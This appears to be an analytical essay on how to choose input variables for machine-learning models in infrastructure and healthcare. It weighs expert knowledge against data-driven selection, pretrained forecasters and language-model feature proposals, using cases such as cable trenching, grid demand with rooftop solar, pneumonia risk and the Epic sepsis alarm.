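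The vehicle's front tools sit about 15 m ahead of the guide, so their effect arrives late. At a typical 250 m/h:

250 m/h ÷ 60 = 4.17 m/min, and 15 m ÷ 4.17 m/min = 3.6 min.

If the jets loosen a patch of soil poorly, the guide reaches it about 3.6 minutes later. At half the speed the delay doubles to 7.2 minutes, so no fixed lag is right for a vehicle that changes speed. Scaramuzza and Tamburri leave speed-dependent lags for future work.

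Four domain experts suggested seven causes of load peaks. The table gives their reasoning, the variable the researchers built for each testable belief, and the outcome at Kaskasi II.

| Suspected cause | Experts' reasoning | Variable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The guide scrapes the side of the trench | None | Untestable |
| Burying the cable deeper | The guide has to push harder | Change in the guide's height since the previous second | Confirmed |
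| Speeding up | The tools have less time to form the trench | Average change in speed over the last 3 seconds, and from 60 to 36 seconds earlier | Unsupported |
| Unsteady instrument loads | Loads stay stable in stable conditions | Variance of the guide's load from 100 to 70 seconds earlier | Confirmed, but less stable |
| Dense or cohesive soil | The soil resists more | Share of each soil layer, averaged over the last 60 seconds | Inconsistent |
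| Raising the front tools | They loosen less soil ahead of the guide | None | Untestable |
| Boulders | Resistance rises suddenly | None | Untestable |

Three of the experts' beliefs could not be tested with the Kaskasi II records, because the uniform sand contained no boulders and gave the crew no reason to steer protectively or raise the tools. The experts may well be right about all three.

To test the others, the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability:

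p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)).

A positive coefficient β means that a peak becomes more likely as the variable rises. With a coefficient of 0.7, for instance, each one-unit increase roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. The team fitted the coefficients for each cable separately and for all cables so far together. They included a variable only if its coefficient mostly kept the sign the experts had predicted. They wrote down the experts' predictions before fitting anything, which makes it harder to fit explanations to the results afterwards, but they did no formal significance tests.

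Burying the cable deeper had a clear effect in the expected direction. Variance in the guide's load was a less consistent predictor, and much of its effect came from a few cables. This variance is also measured by the same sensor as the target, so it is probably more an early symptom than a cause, but a warning system can still use it.

The coefficients for speed were close to zero. Scaramuzza and Tamburri say this refutes a widely held belief, though they also suggest that crews speed up only when conditions are good, which would hide a real effect. The belief seems unsupported rather than refuted, partly because the variables in the table cover no more than the previous 100 seconds. If faster driving leaves the front tools less time to loosen the soil, the effect should reach the guide up to 3.6 minutes later, so the test could have missed what the experts had in mind.

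With the two confirmed beliefs encoded, the model predicted peaks up to three minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.84. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen peak than to a randomly chosen moment without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers always tested the model on the next cable after those in the training set, so none of the training data came from after the test data.

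They also compared the expert model with one that used raw variables and no expert beliefs. At the same share of peaks caught, the expert model gave about half as many false alarms. This is the study's main evidence that the experts' knowledge helped, but the paper describes the raw model's AUC only as "lower" and gives no false-alarm rate for either model. An operator would want those numbers. If peaks take up 1% of the time, and a model catches 80% of them but also sounds an alarm in 10% of non-peak moments, about one alarm in 13 is real. Halving the false alarms raises that only to about one in seven.

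The target is uncertain too. The guide rarely reached its retraction limit, so the team labelled a peak wherever the load rose 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above its recent average, and chose these settings by trial. When the load was steady, a small, harmless rise could count as a peak. The team also estimates that following the model's advice would have cut non-productive time by 11%, based on replaying its recommendations against recorded campaigns. A live trial could give a different result, since a crew may ignore the advice and a different speed would change later loads.

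The team then applied the confirmed variables to South Fork Wind, which had 11 cables in harder and more varied soil. Both effects appeared again, and load variance was more consistent than before. The records there included boulder risk, which had no steady effect by itself but raised the chance of a peak when it coincided with a denser soil layer. Another very dense layer seemed to make peaks less likely, but the researchers looked at the cable concerned and judged the effect spurious. The shares of the soil layers add up to one, so when one share rises, others must fall, and a regression can easily attribute an effect to the wrong layer. South Fork is good evidence that the two variables are useful in different soil, though the paper gives no AUC for that site and both campaigns used the same trencher and industrial partner.

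### Physical relations and rules of thumb

Scaramuzza and Tamburri built unit conversions, the delay formula and the geometry of the soil layers into the data, but required the experts' beliefs about causes to pass a test. This distinction seems right. Covering 15 m at 250 m/h takes 3.6 minutes, so if the records show otherwise, someone has probably misread the distance or the speed. Whether speeding up causes peaks depends on the soil, the crew and the machine, and experienced people can be wrong about it.

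A study of faults on power lines shows how much a physical relation can add. Manikshete, Gujarathi and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification*, trained a model to identify the type of fault from the current and voltage on a line's three conductors, or phases. The model struggled to tell a short circuit between all three phases from one that also involved the ground. Power engineers have a quantity for this, the zero-sequence current:

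I₀ = (Iₐ + I_b + I_c) / 3.

I₀ is the average of the three phase currents. In balanced operation the currents cancel out. At some instant they might be 100, −50 and −50 amperes, so I₀ is zero. If the phases are unbalanced and current can flow to the ground, they might be 100, −50 and −20 amperes, so I₀ is 10. The model already had all three currents, so I₀ adds no new information, but it can still help because the model was a random forest. This is a large set of decision trees that each split the data on one variable at a time, and therefore represent a sum of variables poorly.

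Adding the zero-sequence variables raised the F1 score for that pair of faults from 0.39 to 0.997 on a dataset of 12,001 simulated samples. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, and a perfect score is 1. Field measurements are noisier than simulations, so the gain may be smaller on a real line.

The size and direction of the zero-sequence signal differed between the two simulated networks in the study, so the team let the model learn the threshold instead of fixing one. In one network, the three voltages always summed to zero, which made the zero-sequence voltage useless. A developer who builds in a physical relation still has to check that it is informative on the particular system.

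### Forecasts with and without the experts' inputs

To find out what expert inputs contribute, a developer has to keep the target fixed and change only the inputs. In the nuclear study, Mahamadou Saley and colleagues used expert knowledge to change both. They report that the F1 score for predicting faults 24 hours ahead rose from 12% to 93%, but the new target also increased the number of faults from 73 in 4,666 observations to 1,490 in 5,994. A model that always raised the alarm would have an F1 of about 3% with the old target and 40% with the new one. The inputs also included the cause, severity and consequence of observed faults, and the team used the last two to define the new target. Expert knowledge may have helped a great deal, but how much of the gain came from better inputs cannot be determined from these figures.

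Hong and Lee trained five neural networks to predict hourly electricity demand over the next day in seven US grids. They first used only past demand as input, then added temperature, humidity, wind, sunlight and cloud cover, lagged to match the slow response of buildings. Adding the weather data improved most models on most grids, but by very different amounts. The average error of one model, S-Mamba, fell from 5.95% to 3.63% in New England, where electric heating makes demand sensitive to cold. In the area run by MISO it fell only from 2.33% to 2.16%, probably because local weather averages out over such a large territory. In mild California it rose from 3.17% to 3.62%, and two of the other four models also did slightly worse there.

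The comparison has weaknesses too. Hong and Lee say they used a different procedure for the weather models than for their main benchmark, yet they report identical errors without weather for California, New England, MISO and PJM in both. If they reused the old figures, part of each difference comes from the change of procedure. They also used measured weather, which a control room would not have a day ahead, and did not test the same weather inputs without the lags. The study therefore supports asking for weather inputs in places like New England, but it does not show whether the experts' two-to-six-hour delay improved the forecasts.

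Gains elsewhere in power forecasting look more modest. *Data Model Design for Explainable Machine Learning-based Electricity Applications* (2025) found that using engineered variables instead of raw consumption records to predict household electricity use improved mean percentage error by 3.7 to 4.7 percentage points on three datasets. A utility can run a similar comparison on its own records before buying new sensors, as long as it keeps the labels and test period the same.

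## Letting data or a language model choose the variables

Experts' time is scarce, and some of their beliefs fail when tested, as in the cable-trenching study. A developer could skip the interviews, give a model every recorded signal and let the computer find the useful ones. *On the Role of Domain Experts in Creating Effective Tutoring Systems* (Sreedharan, Sikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider push in AI to play down or reject expert knowledge. It cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that methods relying on more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge, for example in chess and speech recognition.

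The same argument applies to a grid or a pump. An expert's list contains only patterns that people have noticed, and a variable left off it may carry information. Averaging a signal over an hour discards any variation within that hour. If an expert is wrong about a cause, the mistake carries over into the model. With enough records, a flexible model could avoid these problems. Sreedharan and colleagues reject the argument for high-stakes uses such as education, but they accept that it is unclear how to collect experts' knowledge for tasks like vision. A mechanic may likewise hear that a pump sounds wrong without being able to explain how.

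### Selecting from the recorded variables

The lasso is a linear model that drops variables while it is being fitted. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

The first part is half the mean squared error over *n* examples. The second part penalizes the size of the coefficients, and developers set its strength λ by testing several values on records kept out of training. They first rescale the variables so that the choice of units does not affect the penalty.

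If a variable is uncorrelated with the others, the lasso moves its least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.3, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and one of 0.2 becomes 0, which removes its variable from the model. Penalising squared coefficients instead would shrink both coefficients without removing either variable.

The lasso selects variables less reliably when sensors are correlated, as they are in a real plant. If two thermometers on the same bearing give identical readings, coefficients of 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 and 0.25 all produce the same forecast and the same penalty. Tiny differences in noise then determine which thermometer the lasso keeps. The choice hardly affects the forecast, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude that the dropped thermometer doesn't matter.

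Stability selection checks whether a choice depends on such accidents. The developer draws a random half of the records, runs the lasso, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. Only variables that the lasso keeps in a large share of the runs, say 90%, go into the final model. If the lasso keeps *q* of *p* candidates in an average run and the required share is π, the expected number of irrelevant variables in the final set is at most

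q² / ((2π − 1) p).

With 500 sensors, 20 kept per run and a required share of 90%, the formula gives 400 / (0.8 × 500) = 1. It assumes that every irrelevant sensor is equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful in a plant. The two thermometers are a problem here too, because each may be kept in only half the runs, which leaves both below the required 90%. Someone who knows that they measure the same thing can merge them first. For five-minute grid data, drawing whole weeks is safer than splitting the readings into random halves, which will both contain parts of the same storm.

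Dropping variables may not help. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) compared several selection methods on six datasets, training the same type of tree model on the variables each method chose. Keeping every variable gave the best average rank. The lasso did well on most of the datasets, but on one about Parkinson's disease it cut R², the share of variation that the model explains, from 0.884 to 0.671, probably because it only looks for straight-line effects. It could likewise discard outdoor temperature from a demand model, unless someone has already split the variable at 18 °C.

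### Raw signals and pretrained models

A neural network can also learn its own variables from raw signals. Engineers who monitor bearings traditionally calculate how strong the vibration is at the frequency with which the balls pass over a defect. For a defect on the outer ring of a simple bearing this is

f = (N/2) × s × (1 − d/D),

where N is the number of balls, s the shaft's speed in turns per second, d the ball diameter and D the diameter of the circle the balls run in. With nine balls, 25 turns per second and d/D = 0.2, the frequency is 90 Hz. A network trained on the raw waveform has to discover this pattern from examples. If all of them come from a shaft at 25 turns per second, it may learn to react to 90 Hz and miss the same defect at 20 turns per second, where the frequency is 72 Hz. But the network could also pick up a loose bolt, which an engineer watching only the defect frequency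 would overlook.

How well this works depends on the length of the records. Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) say in *FETS Benchmark* that small models with hand-made variables often perform best in energy forecasting because each task has limited historical data. As an exception, they cite six years of hourly Belgian electricity prices, on which a deep network had an error of 12.3%, compared with 13.7% or more for models built from decision trees.

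Pretrained time-series models might remove the need for a long history of local data. Their developers train them on large collections of series from many fields, so a user can get a forecast from recent values without further training, which is called zero-shot use. The model can also take related series, or covariates, such as a weather forecast. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares these inputs to a language model's prompt.

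Obermeier and colleagues tested such models on 54 energy datasets, forecasting one to three days ahead. They measured the root mean squared error as a share of the series' typical size. The pretrained model Chronos-2 had a median error of 0.472 with covariates and 0.573 without. XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, had a median error of 0.611 despite being trained on each dataset's full history. Giving Chronos-2 more than about three weeks of 15-minute readings did not improve its forecasts. Training it further on each dataset raised its median error to 0.599.

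This is strong evidence that a utility can get a good forecast without building its own model, but weaker evidence that it can do without experts. An automatic procedure chose XGBoost's inputs from a list of candidates, and the team tuned its settings on at most 5,000 time steps, or about seven weeks of data. They acknowledge that manual work might have improved the XGBoost model. People also chose the covariates for Chronos-2, including wind speeds at 80, 120 and 180 metres, the heights of turbine hubs. The paper says that covariates require "domain-specific covariate engineering".

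*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) examines how errors in the covariates affect forecasts. It compares Chronos-2, after some further training on each grid, with networks trained from scratch, the best of which was TimesNet. The table shows the average percentage error of day-ahead demand forecasts over a year. The noise in each covariate is measured relative to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of that covariate.

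| Future covariates | Chronos-2, New England | TimesNet, New England | Chronos-2, California | TimesNet, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 4.02 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Exact | 1.67 | 1.91 | 2.13 | 2.40 |
| Noise equal to the typical error | 2.46 | 2.19 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Five times that noise | 7.29 | 5.17 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

Chronos-2 does better than TimesNet when the covariates are absent or exact, but worse when they are noisy. In California, ordinary noise makes Chronos-2 slightly worse than with no future covariates. The noise in this test is independent from hour to hour, whereas a real weather forecast may be too warm all day, so an operator would want to repeat the test with archived forecasts. The New England covariates also include the grid operator's own day-ahead demand forecast, so some of the improvement there probably comes from work the operator's forecasters had already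 done.

Neither study compared a pretrained model with one whose inputs experts had tailored to a particular grid. Obermeier and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on five European electricity markets in which purpose-built models beat every pretrained model, though the pretrained models had no covariates.

### Variables proposed by a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of engineering text, so a developer can ask one which variables matter. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4, given only the variables' names and a description of the task, could choose predictive variables about as well as the lasso.

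The newer comparison by Memar and colleagues is less encouraging. Its two language models received variable names and summary statistics but no individual records, so they could not check whether a variable was related to the target. Across the three datasets with a numerical target, the average R² was 0.701 with all variables, 0.682 with those chosen by Llama-3.3-70B and 0.571 with those chosen by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Variables chosen by statistical methods gave averages from 0.620 to 0.692. The statistical methods had an unfair advantage at first because they could use the test records. When the team removed that advantage and limited these methods to a third of the variables, they still beat a specially trained version of Qwen. Both language models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current one might do much better.

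The experiment on variable names is more worrying for plants. When the team assigned the housing dataset's names to the wrong columns, R² with Qwen's choices fell from 0.886 to 0.542, because Qwen relied on the names despite the mismatched statistics. On the Parkinson's data, replacing the names with meaningless ones reduced R² from 0.712 to 0.296. Plant databases often use sensor codes that outsiders can't interpret, and some sensors have moved since the list was last updated. A technician may need to correct the descriptions before a language model can use them.

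You, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KnowFeat*, give the language model written knowledge and test what it proposes. For detecting money laundering, they supplied descriptions of the columns, 38 risk indicators, 15 detection rules, 12 expert opinions and evidence from 309 court judgments. The language model writes code for a new variable, along with the reasons for it, and the variable then goes through three checks:

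1. The code has to run without errors and return a number for each record.
2. The variable has to separate the two outcomes better than about 95% of randomly generated variables do. It must not largely duplicate an accepted variable or have too many gaps.
3. Adding it has to improve an XGBoost model over five random splits of the data. A variable that fails here can still get in if it helps in combination with others.

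The team ran all these checks on 80% of each dataset and kept the rest for a final test. On 12 public datasets, KnowFeat had the best average rank of seven methods, 2.3. The median gain in AUC over XGBoost with the original variables was only 0.25 percentage points. (KnowFeat won on nine datasets according to the paper's text, but on 11 according to a table.) The largest gain, from 0.737 to 0.853, was in predicting which telephone customers would leave. For that task, the language model had only column names, data types and basic statistics.

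These results provide little evidence about whether written expert knowledge helps. On a heart disease dataset, the AUC was 0.928 with the full set of expert knowledge, the same as with the original variables alone. Three identical runs on a credit dataset gave AUCs from 0.735 to 0.774 and had no variables in common, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. The money-laundering data had the richest expert material, but the original variables already gave an AUC of 0.9997, which left almost no room for improvement. None of the datasets came from infrastructure. A utility could try the method with its failure tables and alarm rules, but engineers would still have to write them.

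### What correlation cannot find

A selection method cannot choose a quantity that nobody recorded. A missing quantity does less harm when the target's own recent values reflect it, and the most harm when it can change before the target shows any sign of the change. In the benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues, Chronos-2 without covariates had a lower median error than XGBoost with them. Adding covariates reduced Chronos-2's median error only from 0.041 to 0.038 for the demand of whole grids and industrial companies, and did not help for households. But it reduced the error from 0.562 to 0.347 for wind and solar power, since yesterday's output does not predict tomorrow's wind well.

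A language model could suggest a missing measurement, such as the pressure drop across a filter, because it draws on knowledge from outside the plant's database. Someone would still have to install the sensor and wait for it to collect data. KnowFeat, however, only builds new variables from existing columns.

Correlation also cannot distinguish causes from symptoms without further assumptions. Causal discovery algorithms look for causes by checking which correlations disappear when another variable is held fixed. Suppose a clogged filter heats a bearing, and the heat increases vibration. Clogging and vibration are then correlated overall, but not among hours with the same bearing temperature. The same pattern would appear if vibration heated the bearing and the heat clogged the filter, or if the heat caused both. An engineer can rule out explanations that make no physical sense, but the algorithm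 needs an experiment, information about timing or a further assumption to choose between them.

Many of these algorithms also assume that no unmeasured quantity affects two of the variables and that a cause is visibly correlated with its effect. Control systems often violate the second assumption. A good controller increases cooling whenever a reactor produces more heat, so the temperature stays nearly constant and looks unrelated to cooling in the records, even though the cooling keeps it steady.

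A symptom is often good enough for a forecast, but the difference between symptom and cause becomes important when people change the system. If bearing temperature predicts failure and the plant then installs a better cooler, the temperature falls while the wear may continue, and the model underestimates the risk of failure. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may adapt to changed conditions because they work from recent readings, but did not test this systematically. Such adaptation would help with a gradual change in demand but not much with the cooler, since recent readings would look normal until a bearing failed.

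### When failures are few

The case for experts is strongest when there are few examples of the event. Suppose a plant has 500 irrelevant sensors and 20 recorded failures. Before any given failure, an irrelevant sensor has a 50% chance of reading above its usual median. The probability that it does so before at least 15 of the 20 failures is 2.1%, so about ten of the 500 sensors will look like good warning signs by chance. With 200 failures and the same 75% threshold, the expected number is practically zero. If an engineer picks five sensors in advance, the expected number of misleading sensors is at most about 0.1, even with only 20 failures. But the developer will miss the real cause if none of those five sensors reflects it.

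A materials science experiment shows how much expert knowledge can add to a small dataset. Forti, Malakhova and colleagues (2025), in *Data-efficient machine-learning of complex Fe–Mo intermetallics using domain knowledge*, trained models on fewer than 300 calculations to predict the energy of iron–molybdenum crystals. The error was about 150 meV per atom when the inputs were standard properties of the atoms. Ordering the same properties by the atoms' positions in the crystal reduced it to about 60, and adding detailed descriptions of each atom's surroundings reduced it to 20–25.

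The experts decided how to describe a crystal. Each description contained between 410 and 1,800 numbers, and an automatic procedure then used the data to select the useful ones. Pump records are noisier than calculated energies, and the theory of pump failure is less exact, so the gain in pump maintenance would probably be smaller.

Pretraining does not clearly solve the problem of small datasets. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that pretrained models did well on data resembling their training data but had high errors on small, specialised datasets, where models designed for the task could match or beat them. That study tested an older generation of models, and all of these comparisons concern forecasting how an existing series will continue. Predicting a pump's first failure is a different task, and three weeks of normal readings may contain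 no sign of the coming failure.

### Where each approach works better

For day-ahead demand on a large, stable grid, a pretrained model is a sensible starting point. It is quick to set up, and the operator finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. Experts can still supply useful covariates, but they should have to show that a special variable improves the forecast. For rare equipment failures, or after a plant has changed its machinery, a short list of variables chosen for known physical reasons seems safer.

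The consequences of errors can change this choice even when there is plenty of data. Obermeier and colleagues did not study asymmetric costs or extreme errors in depth. TrønderEnergi can tolerate an occasional bad day in its automated declaration of grid losses. A control room deciding how much reserve to buy should compare the candidate models on its worst days before trusting the ranking by average error.

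Sometimes an engineer or regulator must also be able to inspect the model. A lasso with ten variables is a formula they can read and challenge term by term. Obermeier and colleagues note that pretrained models give less insight than tree models into how each input affects the forecast. KnowFeat attaches a record to every variable, showing the code, reasoning and rules behind it. Bank staff who reviewed these records said the records cut the time needed to review one variable from two or three hours to 15–30 minutes, but these staff were from the same department as one of the paper's authors. A plausible reason written by a language model can still be false, so the reviewer has to know the subject.

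Trying both approaches costs little compared with interviewing experts. On the money-laundering data, KnowFeat ran for a little over three hours and cost about $2.80 in language-model fees, while collecting the written knowledge took about two person-days. A utility can have experts remove variables that won't be available when the model is in use and name the causes they suspect, then use the lasso or a language model to search for other variables. The experts can then review any new variable that passes testing, and may recognise a cause they had forgotten or a sensor wired to the wrong pump.

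## What goes wrong when a variable is missing or misread

A model with badly chosen variables will usually train without trouble and pass its test. The fault appears later, when something that was constant in the records changes, or when people act on a pattern their own earlier actions created.

### Rooftop solar and the demand forecast

An omitted variable is a quantity that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. It does little harm while it stays constant, because the relationships the model learns already include its usual effect. But rooftop solar grows every year as customers install more panels, and many grid operators, such as NESO, receive no data from those panels.

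AEMO's *Minimum operational demand*, a fact sheet from the operator of Australia's main grids, defines operational demand as the demand that grid-scale generators have to meet, which leaves out what customers generate for themselves:

recorded demand = consumption − capacity × yield,

where the yield is the share of their capacity that the panels produce at that moment.

Suppose a model's inputs include cloud cover but not solar capacity. The region had 200 MW of panels in the year the training records cover, and has 1,000 MW by the time the control room uses the model. At midday, the panels produce 60% of capacity on a clear day and 10% on a cloudy one.

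| | Clear day | Dull day |
|---|---|---|
| Solar output in the training records (200 MW installed) | 120 MW | 20 MW |
| Solar output in use (1,000 MW installed) | 600 MW | 100 MW |
| Forecast of recorded demand is too high by | 480 MW | 80 MW |

The model learned from the records that demand is 100 MW lower under a clear sky than under a cloudy one. That was true at the time, but the difference is now 500 MW.

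Many demand models also use yesterday's demand, but this only partly helps. If the model subtracts yesterday's error from today's forecast, it will be right when one clear day follows another. But on a clear day after a dull one, it subtracts only 80 MW and is still 400 MW too high. On a dull day after a clear one, it subtracts 480 MW and is 400 MW too low.

AEMO's *2025 South Australian Electricity Report* (2025) records that operational demand in South Australia fell to a record −209 MW on Saturday 19 October 2024, meaning that customers as a whole were supplying the grid. The report attributes the long decline in minimum demand to rooftop solar, and the October low to sunshine, mild weather, low weekend consumption and outages at large industrial sites. On an evening the following February, demand peaked at 3,274 MW.

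In the larger market covering eastern and southern Australia, rooftop panels supplied about 15,091 MW at noon on 4 October 2025, or 61% of what customers were consuming. Operational demand fell to 9,666 MW, according to PV Tech's *Australia's NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025). A model using a rooftop capacity figure 10% too low would have over-forecast demand at that moment by about 1,500 MW, or 16%.

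Giving the model the installed capacity may not be enough to fix this. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* tried it for California, using data from a register of solar installations, and found only marginal gains. The paper's explanation is that a model cannot use a fixed capacity figure to separate consumption from unmeasured solar output. There may also be another difficulty. In the equation above, capacity matters only when multiplied by the yield, so a linear model that receives capacity and cloud as separate inputs will make the same correction for capacity on clear and dull days. An engineer who knows this can supply the product as an input.

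*SolarBoost* (2025) models solar output as capacity multiplied by the output of one unit of capacity. It alternates between estimating these two quantities, so it needs no record of how many panels there are, but it needs recorded solar output, which an operator with only net demand lacks. *Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026) estimates capacity from satellite images instead, and checks how far mistakes carry over into the daily load of a local feeder.

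*Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) compares forecasts from two neural networks of the same type, both trained on hourly household data from Houston. One received only past net demand. The other also received past solar output, a simple forecast of solar output and a flag for whether panels were present, and its forecasts were steadier. The paper argues that models without this information tend to make large errors around noon and when solar output changes quickly. The forecasts were only one hour ahead, and the researchers added constructed solar profiles to some of the data, so the results are stronger evidence that solar information helps than of how much it helps.

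Data centres produce the opposite error. PV Tech's *Australia's AEMO forecasts 229TWh of renewable energy generation by 2035* reports that AEMO expects operational consumption to grow from 178 TWh in 2024–25 to about 229 TWh in 2034–35, mainly because of data centres, business electrification and new industrial users. If a data centre that draws a steady 300 MW opens after the training period, the model will forecast 300 MW too little. Yesterday's demand corrects this error better than it corrects the solar error, because the data centre's load barely depends on the weather. For the opening day, or a forecast months ahead, somebody has to ask the team that handles new connections about the new load.

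A forecasting model may also omit batteries and factories that respond to electricity prices but aren't part of the operator's schedule. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting Guidelines* (2025) require AEMO to publish quarterly statistics on the uptake of these resources and on its own forecast accuracy, and to comment each year on how one affects the other. These reports could show forecasters that the model needs an input for these resources, although they do not provide that input.

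### When people's own actions shape the record

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including the problematic rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

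The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor. But according to Caruana's own account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. These patients probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other patients.

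The rule was correct as a forecast of who dies under normal care, but the forecast was meant to help decide who gets that care. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the variable. But they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change the asthma coefficient by hand.

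Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect each one. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The model again found the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. A developer can delete any of these curves, but deleting the one for asthma may not remove the whole pattern, because wheezing is also among the 46 variables and its curve could carry part of the effect.

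Maintenance crews' work affects their failure records in the same way. In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 strongly vibrating pumps, the crew services 950 within a day, and 19 of those (2%) fail in the following month. Of the 50 that the crew does not get to, 15 (30%) fail. The records therefore contain 34 failures among the 1,000 pumps, or 3.4%. If 5% of the quiet pumps fail, a model trained only on vibration and failures will predict that strongly vibrating pumps are less likely to fail than quiet ones. If a manager relied on that prediction to cancel service visits, the failure rate of the strongly vibrating pumps would rise from 3.4% towards 30%.

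The developer can avoid this by recording each visit and its time, and estimating the risk for serviced and unserviced pumps separately. That leaves only 50 unserviced pumps to learn from, and they are a fair sample only if the crew missed them by chance. If the crew skipped the pumps that sounded least bad, the risk for the others without service is above 30%. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data. A utility has more freedom because it can sometimes leave a worn pump running without service while a spare stands ready.

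### Leakage and the sepsis alarm

Leakage is information in the training or test data that will not be available when the model is used. For example, a pump database might have a column for spare parts ordered. Crews order a bearing after they have diagnosed a worn one, so in old records the column predicts failure almost perfectly. But the column is empty before the diagnosis, when a warning would help. Leakage also occurs when data is split carelessly, so that readings from one breakdown end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by recognising that breakdown.

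*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews that found leakage and related faults in many fields. Reviewers found faults in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 3 of 9 in IT operations, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and all 17 in satellite imaging. The reviewers chose which papers to check, and some of these sets are tiny, so the figures are good evidence that leakage is widespread but don't give its rate among models in general, let alone among those that utilities use.

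A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how hard it can be to trace a model's failure to a particular input. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, released the first version in 2018. It had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model uses a form of logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, which it updates regularly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

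*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 stays with an alert. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that these 183 might otherwise have been missed, and that hospitals have to choose between more false alarms and more missed cases.

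Part of the gap comes from how the target variable was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's developers had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores that came after an intervention. Singh described Epic's analysis as based on a different definition, not as wrong.

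Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. They built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. The table gives the AUC of both models.

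| Predictions counted | Epic's model, version 1 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 0.51 |

At this hospital, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians had begun to act. Its inputs include medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and researchers who have studied it say that antibiotics are among them. An antibiotic order is in the patient's record when the model runs, but an alarm based on it comes too late to give the doctor new information.

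It is less certain that the antibiotic input caused the poor result. Kamran and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and some of their figures point to other causes as well. Between the last two rows, the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, but the AUC of the comparison model, which used no orders, also fell by 0.09. Earlier predictions rest on less data, which hurts any model. Stopping the count before blood cultures lowered the AUC of Epic's model to 0.53, a larger drop than for any other single type of order. Retraining the model without antibiotics would test the hypothesis more directly, but Epic's model is proprietary.

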